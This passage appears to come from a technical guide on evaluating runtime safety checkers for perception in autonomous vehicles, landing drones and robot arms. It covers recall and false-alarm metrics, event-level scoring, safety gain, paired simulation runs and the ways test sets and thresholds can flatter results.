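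Such a test set is rarely possible. If a checker catches all of n independent errors, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below about 3/n. Demonstrating the 99.99% coverage in the earlier error budget would therefore take about 30,000 hazardous errors with none missed. At one error per 1,000 hours, as in that example, recording them would take 30 million hours. It is more practical to measure recall on a collection of known errors and the false alarm rate on long stretches of ordinary driving, then combine the two with the formula above. The accuracy of the recall estimate then depends on how well the collection represents the errors that occur in driving.

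### From frames to events

The 36 false alarms an hour in the example are counted in frames, so they might be 36 separate interruptions or three that last 1.2 seconds each. Errors also come in runs of consecutive frames. If each hazardous error lasts ten frames, 0.36 hazardous frames an hour amount to one event every 28 hours. A per-frame recall of 90% could then mean that the checker catches nine of the ten frames in every event, or that it catches nine whole events and misses the tenth entirely. A checker that misses a whole event may let a collision happen, even though its per-frame score is the same.

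Xiong and colleagues counted each unbroken run of alarms as one alarm and each unbroken run of dangerous moments as one episode. They called an alarm false if no dangerous moment occurred during it or in the next three seconds. The checker detected an episode if an alarm occurred during it or in the three seconds before it. With one false alarm every two minutes, their best checker detected between 34% and 54% of the episodes, depending on the driving model. With one every 30 seconds, it detected 71% to 84%.

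These episodes are much more common than real collisions. A planned path counted as dangerous if it came within a metre of another road user, and the driving models produced a new episode every 26 to 45 seconds. Xiong and colleagues also note that 50 minutes of test recordings is too short to establish a rate as low as one false alarm an hour. A checker that raised no false alarms in that time could still have a true rate of up to 3.6 an hour, at 95% confidence.

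Scoring by event instead of by frame can change how well a whole field appears to perform. *From Frames to Events* (2026) examined models that detect unusual human behaviour in video. On one benchmark, all the leading models had a per-frame AUROC above 0.61. When an alarm counted as correct only if it overlapped in time with a real event by at least 20%, their precision was below 10%.

A simpler way to compare checkers is to fix the number of false alarms per hour and count what each one catches. *BATON* (2026) did this for models that predict when a driver will take over from a driver-assistance system. At one false alarm an hour, the best model predicted 28% of the takeovers. A limit on false alarms can be much looser than it appears when it is given as a percentage. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026) reports that its method catches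 23.4% of anomalies at a false alarm rate of 1%, which it describes as a strict budget. A checker that makes ten judgements a second would raise 360 false alarms an hour at that rate.

Event scores also need a deadline, because an alarm in the last frame before a collision would otherwise count as a success. In the earlier example of the pedestrian 22 metres ahead, a delay of a tenth of a second meant the car could not stop in time.

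Frames from the same drive resemble each other, so 1,000 frames from one street contain much less information than 1,000 frames from different streets. Xiong and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole scenes when they calculated the uncertainty. Their precision was 63%, with a 95% interval from 41% to 88%.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Recall and the false alarm rate treat all errors as equally serious and all false alarms as equally costly. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, the 2022 paper that introduced safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost, replaces these counts with two values that the evaluator defines for each input. The safety return S is higher the less harm follows, and the mission return M is higher the more useful work the system does. If f is the perception model, m the checker and f* a model that makes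 no errors, the averages over n test inputs are

safety gain = (1/n) Σ [S(f, m) − S(f)]

residual hazard = (1/n) Σ [S(f*) − S(f, m)]

availability cost = (1/n) Σ [M(f) − M(f, m)]

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the total harm that the model would cause without a checker.

In the simplest case, S is 0 when the model is wrong and the checker is silent, and 1 otherwise. M is 0 when the model is right and the checker raises an alarm, and 1 otherwise. The safety gain is then TP/n, the residual hazard is FN/n and the availability cost is FP/n. Dividing the first two by e, the share of inputs on which the model is wrong, gives the recall and the miss rate. Dividing the availability cost by 1 − e gives the false alarm rate. In the driving example, the safety gain is 0.000009, the residual hazard is 0.000001 and the availability cost is 0.001.

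The definitions become useful when errors differ in severity. The paper mentions a road sign classifier, where reading a stop sign as a speed limit of 30 is worse than reading a limit of 30 as 20. Suppose the classifier misreads 10 stop signs and 90 speed limits in 1,000 images, and the evaluator assigns a harm of 1 to each misread stop sign and 0.05 to each misread speed limit. Checker A catches 2 of the stop sign errors and 80 of the speed limit errors, while checker B catches 9 and 30. A has the higher recall (82% against 39%), but B has the higher safety gain (0.0105 per image against 0.006) because it removes 10.5 of the 14.5 units of harm, while A removes 6.

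The weights are a matter of judgement and should come from the hazard analysis, because a developer who chooses them after seeing the results can favour either checker. The returns can also cover a whole drive, as in the paper's simulation of a car approaching a pedestrian, or the landing site a drone selects in an emergency, as in the paper's test on aerial images.

### Detecting errors or detecting altered images

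Developers often test a checker on how well it flags altered or unfamiliar images, because such images are easy to produce. The same 2022 paper compared this test with one based on the model's actual errors. The researchers trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs in ten classes, and built two checkers. One looked for unusual values inside the classifier, and the other inside a separately trained autoencoder. They then changed the brightness of the test images.

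The autoencoder checker had a safety gain of 0.184 and an availability cost of 0.304 when scored on the classifier's errors, compared with 0.074 and 0.154 for the other checker. A buyer using these scores would have to choose between more safety and fewer false alarms. The autoencoder checker had by far the higher safety gain when both were scored on altered images, which seems to settle the choice in its favor.

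Both checkers look worse once the figures are converted. The autoencoder checker caught 57% of the classifier's errors with a false alarm rate of 45%, only a little better than raising alarms at random. The other caught 23% with a false alarm rate of 23%, which is no better than random. Assuming equal numbers of original and altered images, the autoencoder checker flagged 69% of the altered ones, so it was much better at detecting a change in brightness than at detecting the classifier's errors.

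In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) compared six checkers in 54 combinations of classifier and image set. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall for the classifiers' errors, but not for unfamiliar images. They also used the true labels to simulate a perfect detector of unfamiliar images. When the unfamiliar images showed new classes of object, this detector's median recall for the classifiers' errors was below 93%, because the classifiers also made mistakes on familiar images. Recall was lower for altered images, and many alarms were unnecessary. For example, moderate brightening reduced one classifier's accuracy from 94% to 80%, so four in five alarms about those images would have been false.

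### Checking a runway detector

In April 2026, Dario and colleagues applied the three measures to a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which appeared in the training data. A detection counted as correct only if its box overlapped the true one by at least 70%, and an image counted as an error if it had any missed or false detection. By this standard, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images.

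Three checks ran in sequence. An operating-domain check compared the aircraft's position and angles with the limits of a normal approach. An input check flagged images whose brightness, colour saturation, detail or number of edges was outside the usual range for the training images. An internal check compared the network's final-layer values with those from correct detections. The last two columns of the table show recall and false alarm rate, calculated from the published results.

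| Checker | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| Input | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Internal | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

The safety gains are similar, but only the internal check did much better than random alarms. The comparison is partly unfair to the operating-domain check, which is designed to enforce limits, because the measures penalize an alarm outside those limits whenever the network is right.

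Dario and colleagues describe the three checkers as complementary because their combined gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. However, three independent checkers with the same recalls would together catch about 51% of errors, slightly more than the 48% measured. The false alarms also added up, and the researchers conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

They also degraded the images with changes in brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. In 6 of the 15 cases, the input check left a residual hazard of zero, but it rejected at least 99.8% of the images in each, including almost every one the network had handled correctly. In medium fog, the network's error rate rose only from 20% to 26%, but the input check rejected 79% of the images. With medium frosted blur, the check caught 16% of the errors and had a false alarm rate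 of 22%, which is worse than rejecting images at random.

Dario and colleagues consider high rejection rates acceptable for such images because the images are rare in practice. That may be reasonable when the cause is a faulty camera, but it is harder to accept when the cause is fog and the system is supposed to help pilots land in it.

### How test sets, thresholds and labels can flatter a checker

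Test sets for unfamiliar objects are often too easy. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 images from the validation set of ImageNet, a standard image collection, that turned out to belong to none of its classes. They look much like the familiar images, unlike the obviously different pictures in many older tests. Detectors were tested on telling the two groups apart. When set to judge 95% of one group correctly, every detector misjudged at least 51% of the other. For the best methods trained with labels, this error rate was 3.8 times as high as on NINCO, another recent test set.

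Some test sets also leave out the most dangerous cases. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) found people, a familiar class, in images that were supposed to contain only unfamiliar objects. In one set, the object detector reported nothing in up to 59% of the images. A checker that scores only reported objects has nothing to score in such images, so its results can't show whether it would notice a missed object.

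A checker's test score can be misleadingly high if the developer tunes its threshold on the same kind of problem that the test contains. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 checkers on nine kinds of problem, including new classes, blur and deliberate attacks. Thresholds worked best when the tuning data included the same problem as the test. On the road, the developer often doesn't know what the problem will be, and adding a mixture of other problems to the tuning data didn't make up for this. When the problem is unknown, Dang and colleagues recommend tuning on ordinary data alone and maximising √(recall × (1 − false alarm rate)).

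The F1 score can be a poor guide for setting the threshold. In 116 of 864 experiments, maximising it produced a checker that rejected every test image. If the perception system gets 70% of the tuning images wrong, rejecting every image gives a precision of 70%, a recall of 100% and a respectable F1 of 0.82. Conformal methods instead set the threshold to limit the false alarm rate on separate calibration data, but the limit holds for later data only if they resemble the calibration data.

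A checker with a good AUROC can still perform inconsistently at a fixed threshold. When Yatbaz and colleagues trained their checker three times, its AUROC varied by only about 0.003, but its recall at a fixed threshold averaged 66% and varied by about 10 percentage points. The evaluator should therefore test the trained version and threshold that the vehicle will use.

Labels determine what counts as an error. Yatbaz and colleagues counted an object as detected if the model reported one of the same class within 3 metres, even with a confidence of only 0.1. A planner that ignores such weak detections would not react to the object, but the test would count the checker as correct if it raised no alarm. When the researchers tightened the distance limit, AUROC rose, but the false alarm rate at 95% recall hardly changed.

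Labels can also make a checker look worse than it is. *SAM3-O2D2* uses a second vision model to check each detected object, and flags the object if the second model doesn't find it. According to the labels, it wrongly flagged 5.00% of familiar objects. But 4.73 percentage points came from mistakes by the object detector, and only 0.27 from real objects that the second model failed to confirm. An evaluator can find such cases by inspecting the counted mistakes by hand, as Bansal and colleagues did with the 163 obstacles that their lidar routine appeared to miss.

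## Testing the whole vehicle with and without the checker

Recorded data can show when a checker raises an alarm, but not what happens once the vehicle responds. If the car brakes, its cameras capture different images from those in the recording, and the driver behind has to react. The car may stop short of a pedestrian or in the path of a lorry. An evaluator therefore has to let the whole vehicle drive with and without the checker, usually in simulation, and compare the results.

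### Pairs of runs

The evaluator runs each scenario twice with the same traffic, weather and perception faults, once with the checker and once without. The checker prevented a collision if only the run without it ends in one, and caused a collision if only the run with it does. In all other pairs, the checker did not change whether a collision occurred. Comparing only the total number of collisions does not show how many the checker caused, because a checker that prevents 33 and causes 10 lowers the total by 23, the same as one that prevents 23 and causes none.

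In *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (November 2026) tested a simulated car with and without a checker on 150 scenes in NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator. A vision-language-action model drove the car. The checker ran a separate object detector on the front camera image, estimated the distance to the nearest object in the planned path, and braked if the model had not. The car caused a collision in 35 scenes without the checker and in 12 with it. Comparing the two runs of each scene shows that the checker prevented 26 of the 35 collisions and caused 3 new ones. In 11 of those 26 scenes, however, another vehicle hit the car from behind instead. The number of scenes with such rear-end collisions rose from 15 to 25.

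The simulator's scoring treats a rear-end collision as the other driver's fault and penalises it only lightly. Counting both kinds of collision gives a less flattering result:

| | Collision with the checker | No collision with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| **Collision without the checker** | 31 | 19 |
| **No collision without the checker** | 6 | 94 |

The checker prevented 19 collisions and caused 6, so the total fell by 26%, from 50 to 37. Collisions that the car itself caused fell by 66%. In 6 of the 19 scenes where the checker prevented a collision, the car left the road or strayed too far from its route instead.

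Only the 25 pairs in which the outcome changed provide evidence about the checker's effect. If the checker had no effect, these pairs would split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 19 to 6 would occur by chance about 1.5% of the time.

In ordinary driving, comparing runs with and without the checker would take a huge number of runs. In *Check Your Blind Spots*, preventable collisions occurred in 0.4% to 1.7% of simulated drives. At a rate of 1%, 1,000 pairs of runs would include about 10 collisions without the checker, and a checker that prevented half of them would change about five outcomes. Researchers therefore choose scenarios in which collisions are common. But a checker can cause a collision only in a run that would otherwise have ended safely, so evaluators also need many uneventful drives to measure the harm the checker does.

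### Restoring the exact state

The two runs must be identical until the checker first intervenes. This includes the positions and speeds of the vehicles, the tracker's memory, the controller's internal values, and the random numbers behind sensor noise and traffic. If the second run starts with an empty tracker that needs three frames to confirm an object, the car brakes 0.2 seconds late, which in the earlier example was enough to hit the pedestrian at 17 km/h. The evaluator would then wrongly blame or credit the checker for the difference.

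The cleanest method is to save the complete state just before the hazard and start both runs from copies. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) did this for two simulated cars, one following the other. It copied the simulation at a chosen instant, made the leading car brake in the copy, and let the following car react.

Large simulators often can't repeat a run exactly, for instance because parallel computations finish in a slightly different order each time. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt recorded streets as interactive scenes and measured how often identical runs ended differently. The collision outcome changed in 5.1% of runs with one driving model and 6.1% with another. Suppose an evaluator tested a checker that did nothing, using 1,000 pairs of runs, one with the checker and one without. At a 5% rate, about 50 pairs would have different outcomes, and about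 25 of those would look like prevented collisions.

The AlpaSim results are also noisy. When Hiratsuka and colleagues repeated the runs without the checker, the score changed in 38 of the 150 scenes. Adding the checker changed the score in 51. The repeat ran on different hardware, which may explain part of the variation. Averaged over two runs per scene, the collisions the car caused still fell from 34 to 11 with the checker, a drop much too large to be noise. The smaller counts, such as the three new collisions, are less certain.

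An evaluator can measure the noise directly by adding a third set of runs in which the checker operates but its alarms are disconnected. These runs also show whether the checker's computing load slows the rest of the software.

### Braking early enough to miss the scenario

A checker can avoid a scripted collision without detecting anything. Suppose a simulated pedestrian steps onto the road 10 seconds into the run. At 5 seconds, the checker brakes for a ghost object and delays the car by 2 seconds. At 50 km/h, that puts the car about 28 metres further back when the pedestrian appears, so it has room to stop, and the pair of runs counts as a prevented collision. On a real street, the same delay could just as easily bring the car to a crossing at the moment someone steps out.

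To avoid this, the evaluator can start both runs from a state saved just before the hazard, or make the pedestrian step out when the car is a set distance away. Any intervention before the hazard or fault begins should count as a false alarm, even if the run ends safely.

Evaluators should count runs that end in a stop separately from completed drives and collisions. *AutoAgent0* (2026) adds an independent perception check to existing driving models, tests their planned paths against a set of rules, and searches for another manoeuvre if none passes. In closed-loop tests with three driving models, it increased the share of successful drives, mainly by avoiding collisions. But some of the runs in which it avoided a collision ended with the car stationary, because the system had found no acceptable way to continue. Stopping is better than colliding, but a robotaxi stuck in a traffic lane hasn't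 completed its trip and may endanger others.

### A pedestrian between parked cars

Guerin and colleagues showed in 2022 how far a score on single frames can differ from a count of accidents. In the CARLA simulator, a car drove along a city street until a pedestrian suddenly appeared from between parked cars. The car braked if an object detector, using the camera image, found a pedestrian in a zone ahead. One part of the checker raised an alarm when the image contrast fell too low, and the other when detections were inconsistent from frame to frame, for instance when a new detection suddenly appeared in front of the car. Any alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run.

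The researchers ran the scene 53 times with 12 kinds of image fault, including smoke, rain, sun flare and missing blocks of pixels. They tested most kinds at several strengths, then scored the same checker in two ways.

| Scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| By frame: did the checker flag the detector's errors? | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| By outcome: did the car hit the pedestrian, and how long did it keep driving? | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

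The checker caught 76% of the errors with little downside when scored frame by frame. But it prevented only half of the accidents and reduced the time the vehicle spent driving by 80%.

The availability cost rose sharply because a single alarm ends the drive. The frame scores imply false alarms on about 9% of the frames without an error. If these fell at random, the car would have a 60% chance of stopping needlessly within ten such frames, and each run lasted 220 frames. The safety gain fell because a checker can catch most of the frames with an error and still miss the ones that matter for safety, or raise the alarm only after the car has hit the pedestrian.

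Without the checker, about 15% of the 53 runs, or 8, ended in an accident, and the checker prevented about 4 of these. With so few accidents, its true success rate could be anywhere from 16% to 84%. Two features of the test also favoured the checker. The simulated car stopped instantly, whereas a real car at 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop after the brakes take hold. With the checker, the car was also moving for at most 44 of the 220 frames on average, so in some runs it may have stopped before the pedestrian appeared.

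### Rejecting a safe place to land

A needless stop usually just delays a car, but in the drone experiment from the same paper, a false alarm could be dangerous. The drone can no longer determine its position and must land in a city. A neural network labels each pixel of a camera image with a class such as road, building, tree or low vegetation, and the software proposes circular landing sites that contain no pixels labelled as road or building. The checker examines each site again at full image resolution and rejects it if it finds a forbidden pixel. If no site is left, the drone stops its motors and descends by parachute from wherever it is.

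Guerin and colleagues tested the checker on 420 images, consisting of 70 aerial images and altered versions of them. When they scored it on whether it rejected unsafe sites, its safety gain was 0.805 and its residual hazard was 0.195. They then compared where the drone would have landed with and without the checker. By this measure, the safety gain was 0.108 and the residual hazard was 0.212, so the checker removed only about a third of the hazard.

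The first score ignores safe sites that the checker rejects. Suppose the only proposed site is a lawn, and the checker rejects it because it mistakes a grey path for a road. The drone then opens its parachute above a real road. For that image the safety gain is negative, because the drone would have been safer without the checker. The same can happen to any vehicle whose fallback carries a risk, such as a robotaxi that stops on a level crossing after a false alarm.

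### Acting on the most dangerous possibility

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (September 2026), Miao, Darir and Mitra tested a system that corrects the output of perception instead of raising an alarm. Their simulated car followed another and kept to its lane, with one neural network detecting the car ahead and another detecting the lane. They recorded about 5,000 pairs of perception outputs and true states in varied weather, and trained a further network to estimate, from each output, the range of true states that could have produced it. The controller acts on the most dangerous state in that range. For example, if perception reports a car 30 metres ahead, but the true distance for such reports in fog has ranged from 22 to 33 metres, the controller acts as if the car were 22 metres ahead.

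The researchers combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers into 54 scenarios. They ran each one with perfect perception, with the real networks and with the corrected output. All 54 runs were safe with perfect perception, so any failure in the other runs came from perception errors or from the way the controller handled them. With the real networks, the car hit the car ahead or left its lane in 45 scenarios. The correction made 33 of these (73%) safe. The corrected runs took 2.8% longer on average than runs with perfect perception.

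In the 12 remaining failures, the true state had at some point fallen outside the estimated range. How often the correction worked also depended on the controller. On the same roads and in the same weather, it prevented failure in all 15 unsafe scenarios with one steering method, 12 of 15 with the second and 6 of 15 with the third. Results from testing a checker with one controller may therefore not hold for another.

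The correction caused no new failures, but it had few opportunities to do so. Only nine scenarios were safe without it, all in clear weather. The other five weather settings were extreme cases the researchers selected because perception failed in them, so the 73% doesn't measure how many failures the method would prevent in ordinary driving.

### Braking at the alarm, and the missing control

Chahine, Abanes and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Stress*, published in August, replayed collisions exactly and braked when their checker raised an alarm. The checker uses a by-product of the vehicle's controller. At each step, the controller searches for the cheapest sequence of steering and speed commands that keeps a minimum distance from every obstacle. The calculation also yields a multiplier λ for each distance rule, which measures how much cheaper the best plan would become if that rule were relaxed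 slightly. In a simple braking case,

λ = max(0, a_wanted − a_safe)

where a_wanted is the acceleration the controller would choose without the obstacle and a_safe is the highest acceleration the rule allows. If the controller would hold a steady speed but the rule requires braking at 3 m/s², λ is 3. The checker adds up the multipliers over the next 1.1 seconds of the plan and raises an alarm when the sum rises far enough above its starting level.

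The researchers simulated a one-tenth-scale car crossing the paths of six others. They used 500 scenarios to set the alarm thresholds and 2,000 new ones to test them. Of the 2,000 test runs, 316 ended in a collision, and in 309 of those, braking after the run began could have prevented it. The new checker warned in time in 213 of the 309 cases, while a set of 15 conventional detectors, based on distances and closing speeds, did so in 146. In 85 cases only the new checker warned in time, and in 18 only the conventional set did.

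Chahine and colleagues then reran those 85 cases with full braking from the moment of the alarm and everything else unchanged. The car avoided the collision in 82 of them, or 96.5%. Because the simulator repeats runs bit for bit, the braking must have prevented those collisions. But the experiment does not show how much the timing of the alarm mattered, because the researchers had not yet run a control with the same braking at moments without an alarm.

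In crossing traffic, almost any early stop may keep the car out of the other cars' way. A control experiment could repeat the same 85 scenarios with full braking at times taken at random from other runs. If that avoided 80 collisions, the alarm would have added almost nothing to the effect of braking. If it avoided 30, most of the benefit would come from the alarm's timing.

The way the researchers selected the 85 cases also made a high success rate likely. They counted a warning as timely only if it came at least 0.1 seconds before what they calculated was the last moment when braking could prevent the collision. The reruns mainly confirm that this calculation was nearly always right, and they cover only scenarios that ended in a collision. The researchers had allowed false alarms in up to 10% of the harmless training scenarios, and a full stop in the middle of crossing traffic could cause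 a collision in some of those. To count such collisions, they would have to make the vehicle brake at the false alarms as well.

How the vehicle responds to an alarm matters as much as the alarm itself. In a separate set of merging scenes, yielding in response to the alarm was safe but didn't increase the distance to the other cars, while accelerating took the car off the road.

The main experiment gave the controller exact positions for all the other cars, so it tested a collision checker but not a response to perception errors. When the researchers delayed all measurements by 0.1 seconds, the number of collisions that braking could have prevented rose from 309 to 969. A checker that depends on the controller's view of the road is less useful when that view is wrong. With added noise and missing measurements, the share of preventable collisions that only the new checker caught fell from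 27.5% to 17.0%.

### Warnings without a response

Cheng, Briand and Xie (*EvoEye*, July 2026) used more realistic software. They connected Baidu's Apollo to CARLA and had it process simulated sensor data, so the perception errors were Apollo's own. Their checker reads the outputs of perception, prediction, planning and control over the last ten frames and estimates whether the car will collide within three seconds. They tested it on 100 highway runs with vehicles cutting in, 25 of which ended in a collision, and on 177 runs at an intersection, 92 of which ended in a collision.

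With thresholds set to give false alarms on 5% of frames, the checker flagged 47% of the dangerous frames on the highway and 76% at the intersection. The best of three other checkers flagged 32% and 53%. In the collisions the checker detected, its first warning came an average of 2.3 seconds before the collision on the highway and 2.5 at the intersection. A car with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds needs about 2.5 seconds to stop from 50 km/h at 7 m/s², so many of these warnings might have been early enough to prevent or soften a collision. The study didn't test this, because the car never responded to the warnings. At ten frames a second, a 5% false alarm rate would mean 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds on average, which is too often for a car to brake at each one and still drive normally.

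The researchers also searched for scenarios that the checker judged wrongly and retrained it on them. The retrained checker flagged 40% of dangerous frames, up from 25%, in highway collisions that the original had missed under a stricter threshold. Retraining made almost no difference on the full intersection test.

An earlier system, SPARQ, also proposed a new plan. Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a network to judge whether a planned path is still safe once the system receives the position of a missed object. They created the errors by deleting a vehicle from recorded traffic in Las Vegas. SPARQ recognised 92% of the dangerous plans, and 72% of the plans it labelled dangerous really were. It could compare about 256 alternative plans in 0.024 seconds and choose a safer one. However,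 SPARQ relies on another checker to find the missed object, which is the harder part of the problem. The study scored the plans on recorded scenes and didn't drive them in closed loop, so it didn't measure how many accidents SPARQ would prevent.

### What simulation leaves out

Simulated sensor data can change the errors a checker has to detect. One driving model that Li and colleagues tested had a mean average precision of 0.38 on real images but 0.27 on reconstructions of the same scenes. The reconstructed images get worse as the car moves away from the path of the original recording, as it must when a checker makes it swerve. The researchers therefore marked the moments when the car was close enough to that path for the images to be reliable. Only 64% of the collisions caused by the tested cars happened at those moments. The rest may have come from flaws in the images, and a checker that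 looks for unfamiliar input might raise alarms at the same flaws.

The number of rear-end collisions in a simulation depends on how the other traffic behaves. Some simulators replay recorded vehicles, which can't react when the car ahead brakes. In 656 runs with replayed traffic, Li and colleagues counted 195 collisions that were not the tested car's fault, nearly all of them from behind. When the other vehicles could react, the count fell to 9. A checker tested in replayed traffic would therefore appear to cause collisions that an attentive driver would avoid.

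Reactive traffic can hide the same danger. In a pilot for *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk*, the simulated drivers never hit the car in front, no matter how that car braked, because the standard driver model keeps very large gaps. The study then used a mixture of timid and aggressive drivers, including some who followed as closely as people do in recorded traffic. A test of a braking checker needs drivers like these, or it will underestimate the risk of braking hard unnecessarily.

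Tests can also favour a checker when its designers choose the faults. The 2022 pedestrian test included images with altered contrast, and the checker measured contrast. SPARQ was trained and tested on the same kind of fault, deleted vehicles. Real perception models also make errors that nobody thought to simulate, such as placing a pedestrian in the wrong lane for two seconds.

Tuning on the test scenes has a similar effect. Hiratsuka and colleagues tuned their emergency brake on recordings of the same 150 scenes they later used to test it, and they warn that the gain may be smaller elsewhere. Their first settings would have triggered braking at least a second before 38 of 41 frontal collisions, but also in 29 of 46 harmless runs, mostly because of cars parked at the kerb, so they narrowed the strip of road the checker watched. Of the 12 collisions the car still caused, 6 involved obstacles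 about two metres to the side, which entered the narrower strip too late or not at all.

A buyer can guard against both problems by having someone other than the developer choose the faults and scenarios. The developer should finalize all thresholds before seeing the faults or scenarios, and some of the faults should come from errors that the vehicle's own perception model made on real roads.

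## Judging failure alarms on robot arms by whether acting on them helps

Robot arms controlled by learned policies fail much more often than self-driving cars. In many simulated tests they fail in at least 10% of runs, so a few thousand runs are enough to test whether acting on an alarm improves the outcome. The policy is usually a vision-language-action model. A failure detector scores each step and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a set threshold.

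### Where the scores come from

Many detectors use the policy's internal activity. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) describes how SAFE, an influential detector from 2025, uses a small network trained to estimate from this activity whether the run will fail. The training runs are labelled only as successes or failures, so every moment of a failed run counts as a failure, even if the arm picked up a carrot correctly and dropped it at the end. For *FailureSpot*, people mark where the failure begins in selected runs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this marking by training the detector to give the worst moment of a failed run a higher failure score than the worst moment of a successful one.

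Other detectors measure disagreement between planned actions. A policy might plan ten movements, carry out five and plan again, so that both plans cover the last five movements of the first. If the plans differ widely there, the policy may be unstable. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the outputs of several trained models. But a policy that is consistently wrong may show little disagreement, such as one in *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) that failed to grasp a bowl and went on moving the robot's empty gripper towards the plate.

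A detector can also look for a lack of progress. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the task remains from the policy's internal activity. If successful runs take 20 seconds on average, half the task should remain after 10 seconds. If the estimate is still 80%, the run is 30 percentage points behind. The detector raises an alarm when this lag becomes too large. In simulation, it caught 64% of failures at a 5% false alarm rate, but on average the alarm came only after 60% of the run. On a real arm, its AUROC was 0.92 for moving an open bag of sweets and 0.26, worse than random, for pouring coffee beans, where a spill takes up little of the image. These AUROCs are rough because each task had only 20 runs.

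Finally, some detectors use a world model, a network trained to predict what the cameras will show after the robot's next movements. These detectors raise an alarm when the actual image is unlikely according to the model.

### Perception errors among other failures

Most of these detectors don't distinguish perception errors from other causes of failure. Ma and colleagues, for example, label any moment as a failure if the robot is no longer making meaningful progress, whatever the reason. *I-FailSense* (2025) notes that most studies of robot failures focus on control errors, such as imprecise movements, rather than on misunderstandings of the scene or the instruction.

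Physical failures and wrong decisions are both common. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Body and Soul*, examined 193 failed runs of a policy doing simulated kitchen tasks. They estimate that 53% of the failures were physical, such as a missed grasp, and 43% were wrong decisions. The wrong decisions included choosing the wrong target (24% of all failures) and losing track of the steps (19%). Even choosing the wrong target isn't always a perception error, because a robot that turns the wrong burner knob may have misunderstood either the image or the instruction.

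A detector that catches 90% of all failures may therefore catch a much smaller share of those caused by perception errors. To measure that share, an evaluator has to sort the failures by cause first. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) sorts them by replaying the video and logs of each failed run to find the earliest error that led to the failure. If a robot misjudges the position of a cup, misses it and then drifts off course, the failure counts as a perception error.

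### Setting the threshold from successful runs

Many detectors set their threshold by conformal prediction, which needs only successful runs. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, used it for a surgical robot. They collected 19 successful runs of each task, noted the highest score in each run and sorted these peaks from lowest to highest. They then chose an allowed false alarm rate, α, of 5%. With N calibration runs, the threshold is the peak at position

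k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here k = 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold was the highest of the 19 peaks.

If a new successful run resembles the 19 calibration runs, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it ranks highest and triggers a false alarm is therefore at most 1 in 20, or 5%. With N calibration runs, the method can't guarantee a false alarm rate below 1/(N + 1), so a 1% limit requires at least 99 successful runs.

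The 5% is an average over all the sets of calibration runs that the researchers might have collected. With a set of 19 runs, there is about a 14% chance that the actual false alarm rate is above 10%. The guarantee also applies only to successful runs, so it gives no information about how many failures the detector misses.

Its main weakness is the assumption that new runs resemble the old ones. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that worn hardware, sensor drift, changed surroundings or a different operator can make this assumption false. For example, if a robot is calibrated in the morning, different light in the afternoon may raise its scores even though it is working well. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added runs with extra objects and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data. This improved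 detection in changed conditions, but it can't restore the guarantee for changes that the added runs don't represent.

### Results on the surgical robot

Huang and colleagues tested their method on two simulated tasks, picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post, and on two tasks using a real robot and synthetic tissue. Their world model receives four successive compressed camera images and the next four commanded movements. It learns from successful demonstrations which images usually follow. To score an actual image, the software maps it to a point in a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and calculates the squared distance from the centre. Expected images land closer to the centre, so their scores are lower.

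With a camera on the robot's wrist, the detector caught 95.6% of 320 failed runs and raised false alarms in 2 of 80 successful ones (2.5%). Both false alarms occurred in the ring task, where they affected 10% of the successful runs. With a fixed camera, the detector raised no false alarms but caught only 46.2% of failures. Across four separately trained versions, the wrist-camera detector caught an average of 93.4% of failures, with an average false alarm rate of 4.7%.

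The researchers caused 230 of the 320 failures themselves, for instance by opening the gripper or moving the tissue. The detector caught 98.7% of these, compared with 87.8% of the failures that the policy produced on its own. Among runs with sensing faults, it caught all 40 with simulated blood on the lens and 9 of the 10 with a frozen camera image, though Huang and colleagues note that a simpler check might be enough for a frozen camera.

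An alarm counted as a success if it came at any time after the failure began. The average delay was 0.98 seconds, but it was 3.4 seconds when the needle started in an unfamiliar position. The study didn't test recovery, so it doesn't show whether these alarms came early enough to help.

### Restarting from saved states

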